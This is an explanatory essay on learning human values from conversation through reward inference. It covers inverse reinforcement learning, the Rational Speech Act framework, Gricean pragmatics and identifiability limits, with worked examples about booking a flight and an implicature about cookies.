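# Can conversation be modelled as reward maximisation for learning human values?

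## What it would mean to learn someone's values from conversation

Value learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from their behaviour or words, so that a system can act on it. It is a branch of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Inference is needed because people cannot specify in advance everything they care about in a task. A traveller who asks for a flight to Berlin might want a cheap one that does not leave at four in the morning, and might be willing to change planes if it saved enough money, without saying all of this. Researchers in value learning hope to infer such preferences from what people already say and do.

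Researchers usually represent what someone wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. For a traveller, a non-stop flight at noon might get a 9 and a 4 a.m. flight a 2. An observer sees only what the traveller books, so inferring the numbers requires a behaviour model, a rule for how a person with given wants would act. The observer uses this model to look for numbers that would make the actual bookings likely.

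This is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. One of its founding papers, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), posed the problem for an agent that behaves optimally. People don't, so much later work assumes noisily rational choice: a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a rationality parameter, so good options are likely and bad ones are rare but possible. This model still leaves out what the person believes. Steinhardt and Evans, who have catalogued ways such inferences can go wrong, describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that this person knew the opening hours may conclude that they wanted a walk.

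### Why talk is attractive evidence

Watching people is slow, and it covers only the situations that happen to arise. Conversation has neither limit, because speakers can describe absent things, rare or dangerous options and future situations, and they need no technical training to do it. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of learning to forage for mushrooms. Trial and error could kill the learner, and an afternoon spent watching an expert shows only what the expert picked from the patches they passed. But the expert can also describe a poisonous species that neither of them came across that day.

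A person's choice of words is also evidence of what they value. Suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the expensive one. The booking alone doesn't show which feature mattered. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, point out that the customer could have said "the expensive flight" but didn't, which is a reason to think they cared about the airline.

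In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. LaCroix reasons that problems arise when one party delegates a task to another who lacks information, and that only language can convey that information in as much detail as required. LaCroix treats language as necessary but not sufficient, since people who share a language often fail to align their values.

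A reward function can score an outcome such as a booking, but a sentence is not an outcome. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, ask what the reward of the sentence "Do not go over the water" could be. Their solution treats speaking as a choice. The analyst lists the option set, meaning the things the person could have said instead, and supplies a grounding, which maps each utterance to the action or outcome it asks for or accepts. Adding an assumption such as noisily rational choice gives a speaker model, which is a formula for how likely a person is to say each thing, given what they want and believe. The analyst has to guess the option set, because nobody observes what a speaker considered saying and dropped, and a bad guess can spoil the inference.

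Human listeners also adjust to the speaker. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), people and language models received instructions from two partners, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Lisa was an unreliable guide when the listener had to infer something unsaid. It mattered who was speaking only when an instruction left something out, and the effect was strongest in the human participants.

### Two readings of one reply

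In a constructed example, an assistant, human or software, asks a traveller, "Shall I book the 7 a.m. flight?" After a pause, the traveller says, "Well, it's a bit early, but it could work."

This could be a mild acceptance, in which the traveller finds the flight slightly worth the lost sleep but still mentions the drawback. The assistant should then book it. But it could also be the start of a refusal. People often turn down an offer without saying "no". They hesitate, open with "well", mention a difficulty and leave the other person room to propose something else. In that case the assistant should look for a later flight, and booking this one would be a mistake. If the system stores what it has learned, the mistake would also affect future trips, because the assistant would keep offering early departures to a traveller it wrongly believes will tolerate them.

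Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the speaker model. Write r for what the traveller wants and u for the reply. Bayes' rule gives

P(r | u) ∝ P(u | r) × P(r),

so the probability of a want, given the reply, depends on how likely that reply would be from someone with that want, and on how likely the want was beforehand. Start with even odds that the traveller is content with the 7 a.m. flight. Now suppose (the figures are invented) that content travellers give this hedged reply 20% of the time and otherwise just say yes, while unwilling travellers give it 5% of the time and otherwise say no. The reply then makes it 80% likely that the traveller is content. Next swap the two figures, on the theory that happy people say so and polite people who want to refuse will hedge. The probability falls to 20%. The reply and the starting odds are identical in the two calculations.

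Two disciplines can help us decide which figures to believe. One is formal pragmatics, which starts from the speaker's purposes. Pragmatics is the part of linguistics that studies what speakers communicate beyond the literal content of their words, and its formal branch builds explicit models of the reasoning involved. The tutorial *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* uses the example "Can you pass the salt?" The asker almost certainly knows that the listener can pass it, so the literal question would be pointless, and the listener considers what the asker might be trying to achieve. In the Rational Speech Act model, speaker and listener reason about each other in this way, and the speaker chooses words by their utility. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, report that extended versions of the model can capture hyperbole, irony and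 metaphor. In the traveller's case, a modeller using this approach would ask what the hedged sentence achieved that a plain "yes" or "no" would not.

Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed conversation analysis within sociology from the late 1960s. Analysts transcribe recordings of natural talk in fine detail, including silences, to find the norms that participants hold each other to. Hoey and Kendrick (2017), in *Conversation Analysis*, describe talk in this tradition as a vehicle for action. In one of their examples, a participant whispers, which marks her as not the current speaker and so acknowledges the norm she is departing from. A conversation analyst would hear the pause and the "well" as the usual form of a refusal, and would use "preference" to mean the type of reply that a turn's design invites, whatever the replier wants. If norms shape wording this much,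 people who want very different things can say the same words.

### Three claims in one slogan

"Conversation is reward maximisation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

Learning someone's values from conversation could mean finding a reward function that fits what they say. Such a function always exists, so finding one tells us almost nothing about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, construct one for any behaviour by giving a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person did in each situation and 0 for anything else. Someone who always takes the largest immediate reward will then behave just as the person did. For the traveller, this function rewards pausing and then saying exactly what they said, which fits perfectly but doesn't help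 with the booking. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that every reward function is compatible with the behaviour if the analyst is free to choose how the person's wants lead to actions. The traveller's words are therefore compatible with both loving early mornings and hating them.

On a more substantial, psychological reading, speakers weigh rewards, consciously or not, when they choose their words. That could easily be false of fluent talk, much of which may run on habit, but users of the formal models need not believe it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which is critical of the approach, describes the more modest position that an analyst can model any agent that meets some minimal conditions of rationality *as if* it had ordered preferences and beliefs about how to satisfy them. This position does not assume that speakers calculate anything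 in their heads.

To learn values, an assistant needs the assumption of reward maximisation to lead to correct inferences about what people want. Neither a good fit nor the psychological claim establishes that it will. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time but be badly wrong about their values. Similarly, a speaker might weigh rewards with great care, including the reward for not giving offence, and an analyst who left that one out would mistake courtesy for enthusiasm. Conversely, the inferences could be correct even if speakers weigh nothing, so long as their habits of speech track their wants closely enough.

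Some mismatch between the assumed speaker model and how people really speak (misspecification) is unavoidable, but how much it distorts the inferred values is an open question. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises mathematical results on behaviour in general, and reports that the inference can be surprisingly robust to some errors in the model and surprisingly sensitive to others. A roughly correct speaker model therefore doesn't guarantee accurate inferences unless we know which parts of it are wrong.

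In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day, as people do even with things they care about. After six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, which a model that allows for procrastination never does. Politeness seems likely to cause a similar problem. It pushes what people say in a consistent direction, so collecting more conversation will not average it away as it would random noise. Jeon and colleagues concede that adapting to a person through a misspecified model may do more harm than good, if the system ends up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

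### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Smart and colleagues audited the literature on what a system is supposed to learn. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works on alignment, kept the 94 that treat values as a central concern, and had two annotators read each one. They found neither a definition nor a description of values in 79% of the papers. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, typically as a rater's choice between two responses from a language model, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

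Three of the four starting papers have "human feedback" or "human preferences" in their titles, so a sample built from their citations was bound to lean towards methods that maximise a learned reward. Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising. The annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, which is only modestly better than chance given how lopsided the answers were. They agreed more often on whether a paper relied on preferences. The broad picture from these figures is probably right, but the 79% is best taken as approximate.

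The audit builds on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024), a philosophical critique that disputes the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. That dispute matters, but even a simple preference, such as whether the traveller wants the 7 a.m. flight, is hard to learn from conversation. A method that gets this wrong is unlikely to learn values such as loyalty or fairness.

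### What each kind of evidence can settle

A proof can show what a listener may conclude if people speak as a model assumes, and how much those conclusions change if people depart from the model in a specified way, but it cannot show how people speak.

Laboratory experiments can check an inference against a known answer, because the experimenter assigns the preferences. Lin and colleagues gave each customer in a flight-booking game a randomly drawn set of preferences to communicate, so they could compare what a model inferred with what they had assigned. The setting is somewhat artificial, because players who score points when their partner picks the right flight have good reason to be clear and little reason to be tactful. The traveller's reply is hard to interpret because it is tactful.

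Recordings of natural talk have the opposite trade-off. Hoey and Raymond, in *Managing Conversation Analysis Data*, explain that conversation analysts avoid material that researchers have imagined, recalled or staged. The flight exchange is material of this kind, so it can illustrate a question but isn't evidence. Recordings capture people with real stakes and relationships, but they include no independent record of what each person privately wanted. An analyst can therefore show that a reply works as a refusal without showing that the speaker disliked the offer.

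Kendrick (2017), in *Using Conversation Analysis in the Lab*, argues that natural observation should come first but conversation analysts should also embrace counting and experiments. Counting matters here because a speaker model consists of probabilities. Measurements of timing and of repair (the ways people fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding) can turn a claim like "a pause may signal refusal" into an estimate of how often it does.

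Field studies of people who have to judge from conversation what someone else wants can provide a human benchmark. If close acquaintances often misjudge each other, a machine given the same words would find it at least as hard. Logs of conversations with AI assistants can help show whether people follow the norms of human conversation at all when they talk to software. A traveller who hedges with a travel agent to spare the agent's feelings may tell software directly that seven o'clock is too early.

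## Theory: speakers as utility maximisers

Formal pragmatics grew out of the philosopher H. P. Grice's proposal that talking is a form of rational action, much like helping someone mend a car. If you ask a helper for four screws, you expect four, not two or six. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that listeners have similar expectations of speakers. Under his cooperative principle, speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under his more specific maxims, they should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

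Listeners can use these expectations to work out things that the speaker didn't say. In one of Grice's examples, a tutor writes a testimonial for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, saying only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The tutor must know more than this, and must know that the reader wants more. A tutor who didn't want to cooperate need not have written at all. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy and that the tutor doesn't want to say so. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature.

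Grice saw two gaps in his scheme. He left out maxims such as "Be polite", which speakers also follow and which can produce implicatures of their own. He also stated his maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, which he called too narrow because people also talk to influence what others do. Later modellers have tried to fill both gaps.

### From lanterns to equations

The philosopher David Lewis analysed communication using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, illustrate this with the legend of Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, and hangs one or two lanterns in the belfry. Revere sees only the lanterns and must decide where to mount the defence. Each scores 1 if they use the same code and 0 if they don't.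 One lantern for land and two for sea would work, and so would the reverse. Once each expects the other to follow a particular code, neither can gain by switching alone, and these expectations give the lanterns their meaning.

Lepore and Stone point out that meaning in this sense is very coarse. A single lantern means "they are coming by land" just as much as it means "defend the land side". The game also relies on both players wanting the same thing. A sexton who hoped for a British victory would have a reason to hang the wrong number of lanterns, and if Revere suspected this, he would have a reason to ignore them.

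Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the RSA model in 2012. It combines Grice's cooperative speaker with a signalling game, but the signals are ordinary words that already have literal meanings. Those meanings help with a regress. To interpret what you said, I have to work out how you expected me to interpret it, which depends on what you thought I would think about you, and so on. The blog post *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* describes the usual solution, in which each imagined person is less sophisticated than the one imagining them, until the chain reaches someone who takes words literally.

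The basic model has three layers, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out as equations. In slightly simplified notation they are:

Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ T(u, s) × P(s)

Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U(u, s)), where U(u, s) = log L₀(s | u) − C(u)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, and P(s) is the probability of that state before anyone spoke. T(u, s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for every state and then scale the results to add up to 1. The literal listener therefore discards the states in which the utterance is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

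The speaker knows the state and assigns each utterance u a utility, U. The first part of U is higher when u would make a literal listener more confident of the true state, and C(u) is the cost of saying u. The rationality parameter, α, controls how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. This is the noisily rational choice from the previous section, with utterances as the options. The pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the state from how likely such a speaker would be to say u in each one.

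Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker equation splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. Raising α makes the speaker more informative and more economical but doesn't affect truthfulness, because a false utterance has probability zero whatever α is. Grice had also suspected that Quality has a special status.

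### "Some" and "all"

The sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies" is literally true if Alex ate all of them, but most listeners would take it to mean that some were left. An example with two states (Alex ate all of the cookies, or some but not all) and two utterances ("some" and "all") shows how the model produces this reading. If the states have equal priors, the costs are zero and α is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would assign to the true state.

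A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that Alex ate all the cookies, while one who hears "some" gives a probability of 1/2 each to Alex having eaten them all and having left a few. If Alex ate them all, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 1/2, so a speaker who chooses words in proportion to their scores says "some" with probability 1/3. If Alex left a few, "all" is false and the speaker always says "some". The speaker is thus three times as likely to say "some" when Alex left a few, so a pragmatic listener who hears "some" gives a probability of 3/4 to Alex not having eaten them all.

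The result depends on the settings. With α at 2, the speaker says "some" only 1/5 of the time when all the cookies have been eaten, and the listener's confidence in "not all" rises to 5/6. Now suppose that α is 1, the literal listener's priors are equal, and the pragmatic listener knows Alex well and starts out 90% sure that the cookies are all gone. Hearing "some" lowers that confidence to 75%, so the pragmatic listener still draws the inference but continues to think the cookies are probably all gone.

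The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the possible states. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the same example with four cookies and a separate state for each number that Alex might have eaten. "Some" now fits four states equally well, so the speaker uses it for the all-eaten state only 1/5 of the time. The listener ends up about 94% sure that some cookies are left. Part of that increase comes from the priors, since three of the four states that fit "some" are "not all" states. But the word itself is also stronger evidence that some cookies are left, and would be stronger still with ten cookies. Degen knew of no detailed test of this prediction.

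### What the speaker is trying to achieve

Goodman and Frank describe the RSA model as replacing Grice's maxims with a single utility. Modellers have since included many factors in that utility.

The simplest addition to the speaker's utility is a penalty for effort, which might be measured by an utterance's length or the rarity of its words. Scontras and colleagues distinguish effort from salience, which is how easily an utterance comes to mind. A more rational speaker should try harder to save effort but has no reason to prefer whatever comes to mind first, so α multiplies the effort penalty but not salience. The distinction matters for interpreting hedges. If the traveller in the flight exchange opens with "well" because the word comes readily to mind, the assistant learns little from it about what they want.

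A speaker may also care about only part of the state. Someone who says that their coffee cost a million dollars would be telling an absurd lie if they wanted to convey the price, but they may want to convey only how they felt about it. Scontras and colleagues explain how the model handles this when the topic can vary. A literal listener who believed the statement would infer that the buyer was unhappy, so the utterance conveys the feeling. The pragmatic listener knows that coffee doesn't cost a million dollars, infers that the topic was the feeling, and concludes that the coffee was merely overpriced. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) instead proposes treating relevance as how efficiently an utterance brings the audience's interpretation into line with what the speaker intended. It also cites the view that people can achieve relevance without computing or even representing it, which fits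 the "as if" reading of these models.

Social aims enter the speaker's utility through a weighted sum. In the version that Scontras and colleagues give, the speaker puts a weight x on being informative and 1 − x on how much the listener will like the state that the words literally describe. To show why a vague answer can be the best one, *The alignment model of indirect communication* gives an example in which Alex asks, "How was my poem?" and Bo replies, "It was not bad!"

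Suppose a poor poem is worth 0 to Alex, a middling one 1 and a good one 2 (the values are invented). Bo thinks the poem was middling. "It was middling" conveys exactly that, so it scores 0 on informativeness (the logarithm of 1) and 1 on kindness. "Not bad" leaves a literal listener undecided between middling and good, so it scores −0.69 on informativeness and 1.5 on kindness. Bo gets more utility from "not bad" whenever x is below about 0.42.

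If every sentence is either true or false, the formula rules out white lies unless x is zero, because a false sentence has an informativeness of minus infinity, which no amount of kindness can offset. Bo could be vague about the poem but could never call it wonderful. To allow white lies, a modeller can let truth come in degrees or score it differently. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) scores it differently, giving true utterances a fixed bonus and false ones a fixed penalty, so a large enough benefit to the listener can outweigh the penalty.

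Speakers may also want to look kind, which is different from being kind. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler et al., 2020) combines three speaker goals: conveying information, being kind and presenting oneself in a good light. The third goal requires the speaker to imagine a listener who asks why the speaker chose those words, because a literal listener forms no opinion of the speaker's motives.

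### When the aim is an action

So far the speaker has wanted the listener to believe something. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who cares only about reducing the friend's uncertainty has no reason to mention an oncoming car before a passing cloud. One who wants a particular action might shout, "Cross after that car passes!" One who wants to help the friend choose well might shout, "Look both ways!", which would also be useful at the next junction.

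The last two speakers need a model of how the listener acts. Sumers and colleagues assume that the listener makes a noisily rational choice among the available actions, based on the rewards they expect after hearing the utterance. π(a | u) is the probability that the listener takes action a after hearing utterance u, and R(a, s) is the true reward of that action. A speaker who wants the listener to take a particular action a* has the utility log π(a* | u). A speaker who wants the listener to choose well has a utility equal to the average reward, Σ π(a | u) × R(a, s), summed over the available actions. Sumers and colleagues call the second of these the combined speaker, because it improves the listener's actions by influencing their beliefs.

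In Lewis's signalling games, all three speakers behave identically despite their different aims, because only one action has any value and knowing the state amounts to knowing that action. Sumers and colleagues therefore simulated a richer game. Each object has a colour and a shape, and each colour and each shape is worth some number of points. The speaker knows these values and sends one message, such as "green is worth 2", to a listener who takes it literally and picks one of three objects. The table gives averages over all 84 possible sets of three, and its last column shows how the listener would do if they applied the same message to every set.

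| What the speaker aims at | Messages that are true | Listener picks the best object | Points in the set at hand | Points across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One chosen action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Good choices in general (combined) | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

Speakers who aim to influence the listener's actions mention only features that matter for the decision, and they exaggerate. This roughly doubles the listener's reward, but it creates false beliefs that serve the listener slightly worse than the truth in other decisions. When the combined speaker had to plan for all nine objects at once, the share of true messages rose to 53% and the listener's average reward across sets rose to 0.95. A perfectly rational combined speaker planning this way always told the truth. These results come from simulations with a listener who never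 suspects exaggeration, so they show the consequences of each aim but don't establish which aims people have.

The speaker's aim matters to anyone trying to learn a traveller's preferences. A traveller who says "I can't do mornings" may only want to rule out the 7 a.m. flight. The exaggeration leads to the right booking today, but an assistant that stores it as a fact will stop offering cheap 8 a.m. flights that the traveller would have taken. If people resemble the combined speaker, they should be more accurate when they expect the assistant to reuse what they tell it.

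### Cooperation, alternatives and single turns

Most of these models, including that of Sumers and colleagues, assume a cooperative speaker. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which uses the listener's later reward to model answers to "why?" questions, assumes that the speaker is perfectly cooperative and has no ends of their own. Grice's position was weaker. Davies (2000) argues that linguists have confused Grice's technical term with the everyday notion of cooperation, and that rationality is much more central to Grice's work. Grice considered basing the cooperative principle on a sort of tacit contract between speakers, but found that quarrels and letters fit this badly. Grice hoped instead to show that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation has reason to follow the maxims, but was unsure whether this could be done.

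Cooperation is a default assumption that modellers can change. The survey *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) lists variants in which the speaker and listener have conflicting objectives. Assuming cooperation is reasonable for a traveller and an assistant who works for them. It is much less reasonable if the assistant earns commission, because the traveller then has a reason to understate what they would pay.

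Choosing the option set is a more serious difficulty, because the choice can decide the result. Degen says that RSA "is not a theory of alternatives", and counts this as a potential advantage, since researchers can plug in different sets and test them. Scontras and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed best practice for choosing them. Suppose the two-state cookie example has a third utterance, "some but not all", with zero utterance cost. When Alex has left a few cookies, the speaker now prefers the more precise phrase and says plain "some" only 1/3 of the time, as often as when Alex has eaten them all. The listener then learns nothing from "some" about whether any cookies are left, and no longer infers "not all".

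Degen answers that the longer phrase takes more effort to say, so speakers often settle for "some". In this example, an effort penalty of 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) brings the listener's confidence in "not all" back up to 2/3, and it approaches the original 3/4 as the penalty grows. The repair is sensible, but it makes the strength of the inference depend on a number that nobody observes directly. Conversation makes the problem worse because the traveller could have said yes, said no, asked about later flights, given a reason, or paused for longer. Scontras and colleagues let modellers include silence as an option, but modellers still have to decide whether a short pause before "well" counts as a choice.

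The models also usually cover one utterance at a time. Degen reports extensions to question-and-answer pairs and to partners who gradually settle on shared names for things. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* notes that approaches to longer exchanges tend to simplify something else in return, such as the reasoning about what each person thinks the other is thinking. The traveller's hedge may be useful mainly because it lets the assistant suggest something else before the traveller has to refuse. A model that scores the reply only by what the assistant believes immediately afterwards leaves out that benefit.

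Speakers also differ from how listeners imagine them. Goodman and Frank explain that most research with these models concerns listeners' judgements, and that the models capture listeners' "perhaps optimistic" assumptions about how rational speakers are. Such a model could predict perfectly how people interpret a sentence while being wrong about why anyone says it, which is the part a value learner needs it to get right.

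### Can the framework be wrong?

Modellers have so much freedom over what goes into U that they can respond to almost any failed prediction by adding a term. For example, if speakers are less informative than the model expects, perhaps they were saving effort, and if they say something false, perhaps they were being kind. At the extreme, the result is Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function, which fits any behaviour. Degen calls RSA a framework or research programme. A single failed prediction counts against a particular model within it, but not against the framework itself.

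Its defenders reply that a good addition predicts something new. For example, suppose you hear that John threw fifteen marbles into a pool and that "some of the marbles sank". Marbles nearly always sink, so the basic model predicts that you will still think they all did. People's prior beliefs turned out to have less influence than the model predicts. Degen and colleagues added a variable for the listener's suspicion that something about the situation is abnormal. With this variable, the model also predicts that people who hear the sentence will report that the situation is odd, and their reports tracked its predictions.

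Terms in the speaker's utility can be justified in the same way. If speakers choose words to match what they know, someone who has seen only crumbs on Alex's plate can say "Alex ate some of the pizza" without implying that any is left. Listeners should infer "not all" less often when they know how little the speaker saw, and Scontras and colleagues cite behavioural data that support this.

Statistical comparison provides a further check. Scontras and colleagues recommend Bayes factors, which average a model's fit over all the parameter values that were plausible before seeing the data. A term that fits the data only within a narrow range of values lowers that average, so the method penalises extra terms. Yoon and colleagues report that the model with all three goals outperformed versions with fewer.

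I find that this reply answers the charge that the framework is empty, but it is less help with a single ambiguous remark.

  

Scontras and colleagues describe earlier work on politeness in which the model could infer a speaker's goals from the utterance and the true state, or the true state from the utterance and the goals. An assistant listening to the traveller has only the utterance. To tell a mild acceptance from a polite refusal, it would need to know how much this traveller values courtesy. It could estimate that only from occasions when it had other evidence of what they wanted.

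## Theory: inferring rewards from words, and what can be proved about its limits

To learn what the traveller wants, an assistant has to invert a speaker model, inferring the reward function from the words. Jeon and colleagues give a general method for this, called reward-rational choice. It covers almost any behaviour that reveals what a person wants, including speech, and in each case the analyst has to supply an option set and a grounding.

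Switching off a robot is a simple example. The analyst grounds each of the person's options in what the robot would do next, which is to stand still if the person presses the button and continue along its path if they leave it alone. If the person presses the button, the robot can therefore infer that they would rather it stood still than finished the path.

Write C for the option set, c for the option the person chose, ψ(c) for the outcome it leads to, and r for the reward function. With β as the rationality parameter, which does the same job as α in the RSA model, a noisily rational person chooses c with probability

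P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could lead to several outcomes, their average reward replaces r(ψ(c)). The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the choice to the reward function.

Jeon and colleagues defend the exponential formula because it assumes little. If we know only that the average reward from a person's choices is within a certain margin of the best available, the formula gives the most spread-out (highest-entropy) distribution of choices that fits. A wider margin means a lower β. This is a reasonable default when we know nothing about someone's mistakes, but it is less reasonable for politeness, which affects what people say systematically.

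For language, the option set contains the instructions that make sense in the situation. The grounding maps each instruction to all the behaviour consistent with it, with every possibility equally likely. A robot that never moved would be obeying "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay put would have done better to say "stay there". The formula captures this because "stay there" has a higher average reward for that person. Jeon and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to the RSA model. It is closest to the speaker in Sumers and colleagues' simulations who wants the listener to choose well.

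### The flight exchange in numbers

Suppose that taking the 7 a.m. flight is worth either +1 or −1 to the traveller, and no booking is worth 0. The assistant starts with even odds, sets β to 1, and assumes that the traveller chose between the hedged reply and one alternative with the opposite effect. If the reply is an acceptance, a traveller who wants the flight gives it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and one who doesn't want it gives it with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.27. If the reply is a refusal, the probabilities are swapped.

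| Grounding of the hedged reply | Chance of the reply if they want the flight | Chance of the reply if they don't | Probability that they want it, given the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Book it" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| "Don't book it" | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The words, rewards, starting odds and β are the same in both rows, so the difference between the answers comes entirely from the grounding. Assuming a more rational traveller widens the gap, to 0.95 and 0.05 when β is 3. More conversation also widens it. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes the pieces are independent given the reward function. If the traveller gives the same hedged reply on three trips, the assistant again ends up very confident, at 0.95 or 0.05 depending on the grounding it started with.

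An assistant that admits it is unsure of the grounding still has to get the option set right, meaning the replies the traveller could have given. Suppose the hedged reply leads to a booking half the time. If the traveller's only alternative was a plain "no", the reply makes it 62% likely that they want the flight, because they could have ruled out a booking and didn't. If the only alternative was a plain "yes", the figure is 38%, because they could have guaranteed a booking and didn't. With both alternatives available, it is 50%, and the reply is worthless as evidence. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies errors in the assumed option set, and Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

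A closed question such as "Seven o'clock or nine?" would reduce the guesswork, because the assistant would set out the options itself. The assistant would still need a source for the grounding.

The traveller in this model also has no reason to hedge. Two replies with the same grounding have the same reward, so any traveller is equally likely to give either one. The assistant therefore learns nothing from the pause and the "well" beyond what is already built into the grounding, unless the modeller adds something else, such as a penalty for refusing outright.

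### Many wants fit the same behaviour

Even with the right speaker model, a person's behaviour may not be enough to determine what they want. Ng and Russell acknowledged this in the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning. If a person's reward is zero everywhere, every way of behaving is optimal, so a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes nobody's preferences. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard behaviour models, the remaining ambiguity is also harmless if the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. They cannot guarantee that the reward will carry over to a new environment.

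To see why, imagine two travellers and an airline whose flights are late one time in ten (the figures are invented). One traveller rates an on-time flight 10 and a late one 0. The other doesn't mind delays and rates both 9. Each expects 9 from booking, so they behave identically. If the airline's flights start running late half the time, the first traveller expects only 5 and the second still expects 9. An assistant that had watched them book for years could not tell which one to move to another airline.

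Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which this kind of ambiguity disappears if we can see someone behave optimally in every possible environment. We can't watch anyone that widely, but conversation has the advantage that an assistant can ask about situations it hasn't seen, for example, "Would you still take it if it were often late?"

Asking people what they want does not remove the deeper ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, which is that any reward function fits a person's behaviour if we are free to choose how wants lead to actions. They call this link the *planner*. It contains all of a person's rationality, biases and habits and, when the person is talking, the speaker model.

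Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify a person's reward function by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Someone who competently pursues what they want behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and competently works against their own wants. Turning one description into the other takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its negative.

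Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as short as any explanation can be, at least in what they regard as reasonable programming languages. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally that a faithful explanation would be longer, because it would have to include people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

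Caution doesn't solve the problem either. If an agent knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its losses at least half the worst possible.

How much these limits matter in practice depends on how much we are willing to assume. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions. A designer could build an assistant to assume, for instance, that people rarely work against their own wants. This rules out the reversed explanation but doesn't settle which of the two groundings of the traveller's reply is right, since both describe sensible people trying to get what they want. It does let the assistant learn from later events. If the assistant books the flight and the traveller promptly cancels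 it, the hedge was probably a refusal.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to jointly estimate what an agent wants and how it plans. They study language-model agents playing three games about shared resources. They assume that each agent puts some weight on its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and that its mistakes take a few specific forms, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating its last action or occasionally choosing without regard to value. Each agent was given instructions describing its intended priorities, and the inferred weights broadly matched them, with some divergences.

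Models fitted to one game also helped predict play in the others, while preferences from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not do so consistently. This is encouraging for joint estimation, but the method works by restricting the planner in advance. Applying it to conversation would require justifying a similar restriction for human speakers, who can depart from plain self-expression in many more ways than these agents could misplay a game.

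### Rules that no simple reward can express

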